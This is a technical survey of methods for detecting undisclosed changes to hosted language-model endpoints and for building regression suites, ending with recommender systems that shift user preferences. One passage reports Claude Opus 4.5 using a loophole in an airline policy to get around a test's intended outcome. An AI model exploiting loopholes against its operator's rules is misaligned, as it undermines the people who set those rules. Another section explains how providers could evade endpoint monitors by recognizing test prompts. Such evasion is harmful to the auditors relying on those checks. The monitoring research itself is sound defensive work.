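Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can change how it runs, though customers might expect such models to be more stable because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. The high share partly reflects the sample, since most of the endpoints served open-weight models. Only 37 of the 189 endpoints belonged to OpenAI, xAI or Azure, which mainly offer closed models.

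The study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate, there would have been about six, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the rule could have missed small changes. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded varied `system_fingerprint` values from March to May 2026, after this study, so those values don't contradict it.

Outsiders could rarely confirm what had happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

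### Border inputs

Log-probability tracking works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, and only 23% returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the tokens. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

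Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, and one scores higher by d. At temperature T, the software picks the higher-scoring token with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). The table shows what happens when a small update raises d by 0.01.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied tokens, before the update (d = 0) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Tied tokens, after the update (d = 0.01) | 50.2% | 99.995% |
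| Clear favorite, before the update (d = 1) | 73.1% | 100% |
| Clear favorite, after the update (d = 1.01) | 73.3% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the auditor would need an enormous number of replies to notice either difference. At 0.001, the update is invisible if there was a clear favorite, but if the top options were tied, it makes one of them nearly certain. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test goes to zero without a tie and grows without limit with one, for almost any direction in which the weights might move.

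Rounding makes exact ties for the most likely next token common enough to use, though they should otherwise be extremely rare. To find them, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any prompt that gets more than one answer as a border input. The search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

The auditor then samples five border inputs 50 times each for reference, and three times each at every later check. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two samples. But for a border input with two equally likely tokens, three replies will match by chance 25% of the time. For continuous monitoring, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore averaged the results over the border inputs and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

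On a version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing needed $67 to reach 0.88, even at temperature zero. Daily checks of 53 real endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model on January 29, 2026.

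B3IT relies on a temperature near zero, so it can't work as designed on models such as GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't accept a custom temperature. It also requires access to the first token the model writes. The search failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the model reasons before it answers and the API hides the reasoning.

### Adding up evidence over time

An auditor who tests an unchanged endpoint every hour at the 5% significance level will get about 438 false alarms a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* by adding up evidence from successive tests.

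Stability Monitor makes a fingerprint of an endpoint from 800 short requests. It converts the replies into vectors (lists of numbers that represent the text) and compares each new fingerprint with a baseline, using a measure closely related to the MMD. It then shuffles the vectors to get a p-value for each comparison and converts the p-values into e-values.

An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. One standard way to convert a p-value to an e-value is e = 1 / (2√p), which turns 0.04 into 2.5, 0.25 into 1 and 0.64 into about 0.6. If the tests are independent, the auditor can multiply the e-values together and raise an alarm when the running product reaches 20. On an unchanged endpoint, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring goes on. Three p-values of 0.04 in a row give a product of 15.6, and a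 fourth raises it to 39, enough for an alarm. But comparisons with a shared baseline aren't fully independent, since an unusual baseline would make every later fingerprint look a little different.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system by making five kinds of change to a model they hosted themselves. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and a compressed model at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change produced exactly one alarm, which is encouraging, but the trials were too few and too short to give a good estimate of how often false alarms would occur over a year.

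The team also monitored several providers of the open-weight model Kimi-K2 in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which developed the model, was perfectly stable, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm. DeepInfra may not have been updating anything. Replies can vary constantly when a provider spreads requests over different kinds of hardware, and the method can't easily distinguish this variation from a series of updates.

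False alarms also matter more when real changes are rare. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from their one-token answers to simple prompts. With about 120 queries, it rejected the right model 10.6% of the time and accepted a wrong one equally often. If an auditor uses a test with those error rates on 1,000 endpoints, of which 10 have changed, it will flag about 9 of the 10 and about 105 of the other 990, so only 8% of the alarms will be real. Retesting the flagged endpoints with fresh samples would remove most of the false alarms if they came from chance rather than a lasting difference such as server load.

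### How providers can avoid detection

A provider can make these tests more expensive without meaning to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API. An auditor who needs only one token through OpenRouter has to pay for 16.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the test requests, since few customers send the letter "x" every hour. It could then keep answering them with the old model, or store the old log probabilities and return those. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such tricks would create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This may deter a large company, but it is less likely to deter an obscure reseller.

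Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, study relays, which are resellers that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. A relay can charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one. Their test sends five simple multiple-choice prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored sample from the official model. For four models they examined closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit.

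A relay could try to avoid detection by replacing the model for only some requests. If it replaces a share s of them, each difference in the answers' probabilities is s times as large as under full replacement, and the auditor needs roughly 1/s² times as many replies. At s = 0.1, that is 100 times as many. Miao and colleagues also estimated the share in simulations. When a relay replaced half of the requests, their estimates were typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 replies per prompt and 3 points with 200.

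These estimates assume that the relay chooses requests at random. If it recognizes the test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model, the auditor will find nothing wrong. The best defense is prompts that look like ordinary traffic, such as archived customer questions. Model Equality Testing works with such prompts because it compares whole replies, though it costs more than sending a single letter.

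### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of model changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the study measured the effects of a labeled update and didn't have to detect a hidden one.

GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and its average reply shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider, even though GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

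In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI Snake Oil, 2023), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from behavior and report no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. A model acquires its capabilities during pre-training, which costs too much to repeat, but later fine-tuning can greatly change how it responds to a particular prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the first version of the study, which had used only prime numbers. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the March model almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June model almost always answered that it was composite. On a test containing only primes, that switch looks like a collapse in ability. The decline disappeared when they used 500 composite numbers.

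The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this set. The June model's score could still come from such a model, but the March model's is too high. Chen and colleagues trace much of the difference to an instruction to reason step by step, which raised the March model's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June model did not follow the instruction and gained only 0.1 points. The two versions were 32.9 points apart with the instruction and 8.6 points apart without it.

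This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, since a model that no longer writes out its reasoning for one prompt may still do so for another. But a developer whose software depended on the original prompt had a problem either way. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

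### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that a system's replies have changed, but not which layer caused the change. When Stability Monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The change B3IT found at Together AI, however, was one model replacing another.

Miao and colleagues tested this by changing only the model's configuration. For some models, even a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature often caused an alarm. Larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, caused one every time for GPT-6 Sol. If the auditor has stored samples from several models, the test can pick the one that matches best, and in simulations it was right 98% of the time with only five replies to each prompt. But this works only if the provider actually replaced the model with one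 the auditor has on file. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar test to an AI agent's choice of tools, which can show what kind of behavior changed but not why.

An alarm also does not show whether the change was harmful. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared endpoints on programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Two versions of a Llama model, for example, had a large MMD between them even though both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense. One change that Chauvin and colleagues found at the provider Chutes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

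Suppose the billing assistant's score drops in June, and a monitor recorded a change at the endpoint on June 3. The company has good reason to suspect an update, especially if the score fell within a day or two of that change. But the billing questions may have become harder that same week, so the company still needs a crossed comparison. If the monitor recorded nothing, an update is less likely, but the provider could have changed a filter that affects only questions about money, and the monitor's prompt, the letter "x", would not trigger it.

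The monitor also can't show whether the company's objective was right, because it compares replies without grading them.

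## Behavioral regression suites

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a company reruns after each change to a system to find regressions, meaning behavior that has got worse. Unlike a monitor that only compares replies, a suite grades them. The grades depend on what the test writers considered a good reply at the time, so a suite can have the same faults as any other objective.

### Building a suite

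Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a company can find in its bug tracker and support queue. A small suite is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. Anthropic's course page *continuous evals in ci* advises the team responsible for each incident to turn it into a permanent test.

Suppose the billing assistant once gave a customer with two accounts the balance of the wrong one. The company saves her question, both accounts and that day's price list. It then writes down that any acceptable reply must give the right balance, name the account and reveal nothing about other customers. The test doesn't require particular wording, since many replies would be correct. According to Anthropic, a task is clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a reply.

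A suite also needs cases in which the assistant should not act. If every refund test involves a customer who is owed money, an assistant that refunds everybody will pass. When Anthropic tested Claude's web search, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Past failures are not typical of ordinary traffic, so the company should add a random sample of everyday questions if it wants the pass rate to measure everyday performance.

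*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen suite whenever the model, the prompts, the document ranking or the underlying documents change. A hosted model can change without notice, so a company that uses one should also run the suite on a schedule.

One run per test is often too few. An assistant that passes a test 75% of the time will pass it three times in a row only 42% of the time. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore adds an "inconclusive" verdict to pass and fail, for tests with too few runs to separate a real decline from chance. If the company already knows that the old pass rate is near 90%, detecting a 10-point drop in one scenario takes about 100 runs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. If it has to estimate the old rate as well, it needs roughly 200 runs of each version. At 100 runs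 each, 50 scenarios take 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents at Bhardwaj's prices. Bhardwaj reduced the number of runs by 78% with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Rerunning an agent that uses tools may not reproduce the situation that caused a failure. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model reply and tool result during an incident, then replays some of them while new code handles the rest. On six recorded failures with simulated model replies, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. But a test that replays the old model's replies doesn't run a new model, so it can find faults only in new code.

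Finally, as with an audit, the company should set its thresholds before it sees the new version's results.

### Keeping the grader fixed

A program that checks whether a balance is correct stays the same until somebody edits it, but a language model used as a judge needs to be pinned to one version. When Zhang and Yang replaced one Mistral judge with its successor, 59% of the top-rated proposals were different, although both judges rated the same set.

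A company that can't keep its judge on a fixed version can still monitor it for changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) sets aside a group of old replies with human grades, called anchors, and has the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. Changes to the assistant can't affect these old replies, so if the judge's scores move away from the human grades, the judge has changed. When the score for new replies falls, Li attributes the fall to the judge if the anchor scores trigger an alarm first or within a fixed period afterwards, and to the assistant otherwise.

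Li tested the rule by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rule identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to stricter grading instructions, it identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

If the judge and the assistant change together, Li's rule attributes the change only to the judge, so the company has to repair the judge and run the check again. The method also can't detect a change in what people want, because the human grades on the anchors never change.

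### CheckList's three test types

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted behavioral testing from software engineering to language models. Its method, CheckList, uses a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, and a column for each of three types of test.

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple cases with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should count as negative.
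- **Invariance tests** make a change that shouldn't matter. Replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline shouldn't change the tweet's sentiment.
- **Directional expectation tests** make a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive.

Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of one set of negation tests, 20.8% of the tests that changed a location and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. A version of the RoBERTa model failed 54.8% of cases such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." even though it had 94.8% accuracy on a standard benchmark. In a user study, people who used the testing tool CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

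Invariance and directional tests don't need a correct answer for every case, so they suit systems with many acceptable replies. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to the same approach for agents, whose exact output varies from run to run. These tests still depend on assumptions about the world. A billing suite might require the same answer wherever the customer lives, and that test would become wrong if a state introduced a tax on the service.

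*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. Most had some quality checks, but these often didn't cover the whole workflow. The study recommends more tests of sensitive actions and of tasks that use several tools in sequence.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases that the old version got right. If an old version passes 450 of 500 tests and the new one fails 30 of those 450, the rate is 6.0% by the first definition and 6.7% by the second.

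*MUSCLE* (2024) found many negative flips in language model updates within several model families, and more of them when the new model was only slightly better overall.

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) used five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to label comments as toxic or non-toxic, with four prompts and two datasets. They treated each pair of models as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of these, and about 70% of the declines were larger than 5 points. One update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on general internet comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on GitHub discussions.

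The best prompt changed too. On the internet comments, a detailed description of toxicity worked best with four of the models, but with the newest one it scored 73.3%, while a short instruction with two examples scored 82.0%. A company that tested only its existing prompt would have underestimated the new model.

However, accuracy is a weak measure for the internet comments. Only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic, so a program that labeled every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model in the study. The changes in accuracy on that dataset mostly reflect how often the models wrongly flagged harmless comments.

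Average scores understate how much individual results changed. Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of all predictions went from right to wrong in an update, a change called a negative flip. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 87.9% still broke at least one correct prediction. On GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the data but 90% of the negative flips. A moderation tool with such an update would let more abuse through, even if its average score hardly changed.

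Ma and colleagues argue that a language model's tests should apply to slices, or groups of related cases, with a threshold for each group. A single case flips between passing and failing too easily to be a useful test, and the overall average is too coarse to show what broke. *CASPER* (2026) builds on this work by automating the choice of slices. It looks for groups of similar cases on which the model performs uniformly well or badly.

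Nobody has a reliable way to predict which cases an update will break, though testing only those cases would take less work. Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs across five updates of open-weight models. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, where it ranked a negative flip as riskier than an unbroken case 82% to 85% of the time on the main benchmark. But that test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, and a company often doesn't know which those are. Without that information, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. Measures of how far the two models' probabilities differed helped more often with code and hard mathematics, though no single measure worked best for every update.

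Regression suites can favor the old model, as a production case shows. Tursio, which makes a search tool for business databases, had written prompts that passed its entire suite with GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5 Preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. For example, it no longer sorted results by date unless a prompt asked for it. More explicit prompts restored the score to 100%.

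These figures don't show that GPT-4.1 was worse at the job, because Tursio had refined its prompts until the old model passed every test. A new model could only equal that score or fall below it. The team also recognized that its tests protected only the current workload, and built a second set of 110 questions from hundreds of customers' workloads.

Some negative flips concern the form of a reply. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that different Claude versions added explanations to replies that should have contained only code, wrapped data in extra fields or wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Any of these could break a program that reads the replies. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change may be the cause, but ordinary variation between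 runs could also explain a single failure.

### Averages and individual failures

Suppose the billing suite has 500 tests. After an update, 30 tests that used to pass now fail, and 18 that used to fail now pass. Twelve fewer tests pass overall, so the score falls by 2.4 percentage points.

McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, compares two versions using only the tests on which their results differ. With b new failures and c new passes, the statistic is

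(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3.0

If the two versions were equally good, a value this large would occur about 8% of the time. For detecting declines, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact one-sided version of this test. It gives the probability of at least 30 heads in 48 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 5.6%. By the usual 5% standard, neither test gives enough evidence that the assistant has got worse on average.

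But 30 behaviors have stopped working. If one of them is keeping customers' balances private, the 18 improvements don't make up for it. The next table shows how little you can tell from the change in score about the number of broken behaviors.

| New failures | New passes | Change in score | McNemar's statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | −2.4 points | 12.0 | 0.0005 |
| 30 | 18 | −2.4 points | 3.0 | 0.08 |
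| 100 | 88 | −2.4 points | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 60 | +6.0 points | 10.0 | 0.002 |

The first three updates lower the score equally, but the evidence of an overall decline is weakest for the update that breaks the most tests. The last update is clearly an improvement on average, but it breaks as many tests as the update in the example.

The company therefore needs one rule for the average and another for individual failures. For the average, it could block an update if McNemar's test shows a statistically significant decline, or if the score falls by more than an amount it chose beforehand. The second condition matters in a small suite, where even a serious decline may not be statistically significant.

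The company can list a few behaviors that must never fail, such as keeping customers' details private, and block any update that breaks one. It can't treat all 500 tests this way, because if each had a 1% chance of failing at random, at least one would fail in more than 99% of runs. Somebody should read the new failures in the other tests and look for a pattern. If 20 of the 30 concern refunds and the suite has 40 refund tests, the assistant may have lost half its ability to handle refunds.

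Some of the 30 failures may be chance. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. At that rate, about 6 or 7 of 500 tests would flip, far fewer than 48, though more would flip if the assistant picked its words more randomly. The company should rerun both versions on all 48 tests. Rerunning only the new failures would make the new version look better than it is, because it could clear tests the version failed by chance but wouldn't catch those it passed by chance.

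To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping tests that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions on which its result never changed. This cut a benchmark of 12,032 questions almost in half and kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. The method is good for measuring small changes in the average, but relying on it to protect individual behaviors after a model change is risky. In the toxicity study, 63.8% of the negative flips occurred on cases where the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.

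### When graders change their criteria

A fixed threshold is useful only if the criteria behind it stay the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models as they wrote checks for a tool that extracts names from tweets. A program called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote code or judge prompts to apply them. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used those marks to choose which checks to keep.

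Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes and reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant, who reconsidered the rule about hashtags after noticing that the model sometimes kept the "#" and sometimes removed it, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

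Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw. A new model produces new outputs, so an update could change the criteria again. The evidence is limited because the study had few participants, each working briefly on a task the researchers chose. People who know their own product well may start with firmer criteria. But the result fits the paper's comparison with teachers, who often revise their grading rules as they see what students get wrong.

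When a grader sees a new mistake and adds a rule against it to the suite, the company may be learning something it had wanted all along. But when a grader relaxes a requirement from "all" to "most" because the model can't meet it, the grader is lowering the standard to fit the system. If this happens at every update, the suite could keep passing a system that is getting worse.

The company can reduce the problem by having people grade a batch of the old version's replies before the criteria are final. They will still find things they missed when the new version arrives. They should then add the new rule, record the date, and regrade both versions under both the original and the revised criteria.

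### Stale expected answers

A test's expected answer can become wrong even if nobody changes the test. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared the answer keys of several factual benchmarks with current information in July 2025. Of the questions whose answers can change over time, 24% to 64% had outdated answers, depending on the benchmark. Newer models tended to lose more points on these questions because they more often gave the up-to-date answer. An upgrade that makes a model more accurate can therefore cause negative flips.

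Suppose the late fee that the billing assistant quotes rises from $10 to $15 in June. A test written in January still lists $10 as the right answer, so an assistant that correctly follows the change will fail it. Saving January's price list with the test and having the assistant read it fixes this, because $10 is correct under that list. Saved documents don't help when the company changes what it wants from a reply. If the company started asking for replies to include the next step only in May, the January test won't check for it, whatever documents are saved with the test.

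The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the company believes that short replies are good, and writes tests that pass only replies under 50 words. If customers need longer explanations, every month the suite will pass an assistant that leaves them confused.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the test or the system is at fault. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it used a loophole in the airline's policy to reach what Anthropic considered a better solution for the customer. An airline that wanted its policy enforced might still consider that a failure. Before changing the expected answer, the company has to decide whose intended outcome the test represents.

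Other failures come from grading mistakes. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of research tasks, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". It scored 95% after corrections to the tests and a switch to a less restrictive setup for running the model. Anthropic recommends reading the full records of failed runs to see whether the system made a real mistake.

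### A suite in three parts

The company can maintain three sets of checks, because no single set can both stay fixed for comparison and keep up with what customers need.

- **A frozen core:** the same cases, saved documents, criteria and grader every time. It includes the behaviors that must never fail.
- **A recent sample:** perhaps 200 random questions from the past month, graded by the current written criteria. The company keeps each month's sample so that it can run later versions on it.
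- **Direct checks of the intended outcome:** evidence that doesn't depend on the suite's criteria, such as whether the customer's account was correct a month later, whether they had to call again and whether they say the problem was solved.

Each test should have a dated reason. For a test involving a customer with two accounts, it might read, "Added March 4 after the assistant gave the balance of the wrong account. Remove if customers can no longer hold two accounts." Anyone who later wants to change the expected answer can then see whether the original reason still applies. They should keep the old version of the test and the reason for replacing it, because a series of edits that each help the latest release pass would suggest that people are changing the tests to fit the system.

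The three sets can give different results, and the pattern of results helps identify the fault. The table assumes the company has already confirmed that its grader hasn't changed.

| Frozen core | Recent sample | Direct checks | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Get worse | An update damaged the system |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The core has stale answers or tests something customers no longer need |
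| Steady | Falls | Get worse | Customers are asking new kinds of questions, or the right answers have changed |
| Steady | Steady | Poor since launch | The objective was wrong from the start |
| Steady | Steady | Good at launch, worse now | The target has drifted and the criteria haven't kept up |
| Rises | Rises | Get worse after an update | Stronger optimization has exposed a flaw in the objective |

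A wrong objective and a drifting target can produce the same results in the first two columns, because both sets of tests use written criteria that may not match the intended outcome. Only the direct checks can tell the two problems apart, and only if the company started those checks at launch.

The table gives a starting point for an investigation, since two faults can occur together. If an update and a confusing new bill arrive in the same week, results on all three sets may get worse, and the company would need a crossed comparison to measure how much each contributed. Small samples can also hide a slow change. With 200 direct checks a month and a success rate of 80%, the standard error of the difference between two months is 4 points. A drift of 1 point a month would look steady from one month to the next, so the company should compare each month with launch as well as with the previous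 month.

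## Recommender systems and changing user preferences

A billing assistant can't change how much a customer owes. A recommender can change what its users like, because the videos someone watches this month may affect what they want to watch next month. It can therefore alter the standard by which its operator judges it. This happens through a feedback loop:

1. The model predicts how likely each user is to click on, like, comment on or hide each available item.
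2. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the items with the highest totals.
3. Users respond to the items they see, and can't respond to the rest.
4. The operator trains the next model on those responses.

Suppose the average user of a video site watches for 30 minutes a day in January and 36 in June, and most of the increase comes from true-crime clips. At least four explanations fit:

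- The site got better at finding crime clips for people who already liked them.
- A famous trial made people more interested in crime.
- Months of crime clips gave users a taste for them that they wouldn't otherwise have had.
- Users always found the clips hard to stop watching but not worth the time, and the model learned to show more of them.

The viewing log could look the same in all four cases. In the first, nothing is wrong. In the second and third, users' tastes have changed, but the recommender caused the change only in the third. In the fourth, watch time was the wrong objective from the start, and better optimization made the problem worse.

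Engineers who only want to predict the next click may not need to know why a user's tastes changed. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a recommender that attributes changes in taste to unobserved outside factors, such as a pregnancy. They left out the influence of past interactions because they considered it weaker and hard to infer from the logs, and their tests supported the simpler model. But such a model would attribute a taste that the recommender had created to outside factors, and adapt to it.

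### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes models that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after an operator deploys a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on the data that result from using it:

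PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), over cases Z from D(θ)

Retraining doesn't minimize this quantity directly. It takes the data produced under the current model, θₜ, and finds the parameters that fit those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ), over cases Z from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

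Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a site with two kinds of video. Without a recommender, viewers click on 70% of crime clips and 30% of gardening clips. Every 10 points by which the model's prediction for crime clips exceeds 50% raises the click rate for crime clips by 2 points and lowers the rate for gardening clips by 2.

The first model learns from data collected before launch and predicts a 70% click rate for crime clips. Viewers then click on 74% of them. The operator retrains, the new model predicts 74%, and the click rate rises to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual click rates both settle at 75%.

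| | Predicted clicks on crime clips | Actual clicks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest average error, even though its predictions are off by almost 7 points. Its exaggerated predictions push the click rates further from 50%, which makes individual clicks easier to predict. That doesn't make viewers any better off, so the model is optimal only by the standard of its loss function. *When Predictions Shape Reality* similarly distinguishes needing accurate predictions from wanting to move an outcome in a chosen direction.

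Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too sharply to changes in the model. With one more condition on the loss, stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example outside these conditions in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

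Logs from a stable model can mislead an operator who is looking for drift. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that looks optimal on the data it induces. Once the video site's click rate reaches 75%, predictions match clicks and the drift alarms stop. The operator could easily conclude that retraining had caught up with a change in taste, when the system itself had raised the rate from 70%. To measure the original rate, the operator needs to observe people who haven't been using the recommender.

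The framework also assumes that deploying the same model at different times produces the same data. But people remember what they have watched. If the site put January's model back in June, viewers who had spent five months watching crime clips might not return to their January habits, so a rollback can fail to undo a change the newer model caused.

### Estimating induced preference shifts

Ideally, an operator would know how a recommender will change people's tastes before deploying it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this from the logs of earlier systems.

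They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as another list, x. The value of the item to the user is the product uₜ · x. Nobody can observe uₜ directly, so the method assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices: the more a user values an item, the more likely they are to pick it. It then works in four steps:

1. Train a neural network on past sets of recommendations and the choices people made from them. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and training adjusts it until those estimates, combined with the choice rule, predict the user's next choice well.
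2. Simulate the new recommender. Let it offer some items, draw a choice from the user model, add that choice to the user's history and repeat.
3. Simulate the same users with a recommender that picks items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".
4. Take the items that users chose under the new recommender, and value them by three sets of preferences: the ones users have developed under it, the ones they started with and the ones they would have developed under the random feed.

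An operator can score recommended items by three sets of preferences: those users have after using the recommender, those they had at the start, and those they would be expected to have after using a random feed. If the items score well only by the first set, the recommender may have taught people to like what it offers. The operator can also train a recommender to score well by all three, which penalizes it for changing tastes in ways the random feed would not.

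Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because they needed to know the users' true preferences. The data consisted of 10,000 histories of ten choices each. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the available items could satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so the recommender could perform better by pushing users toward those tastes.

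They compared a short-term system, which maximized immediate engagement, with a long-term system that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole history. These are the scores when the researchers used the users' true preferences:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
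| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term system had the highest engagement, but its items had slightly negative value by users' original tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which a commercial platform would notice. The penalized systems also had higher totals partly because the researchers trained them to raise that total.

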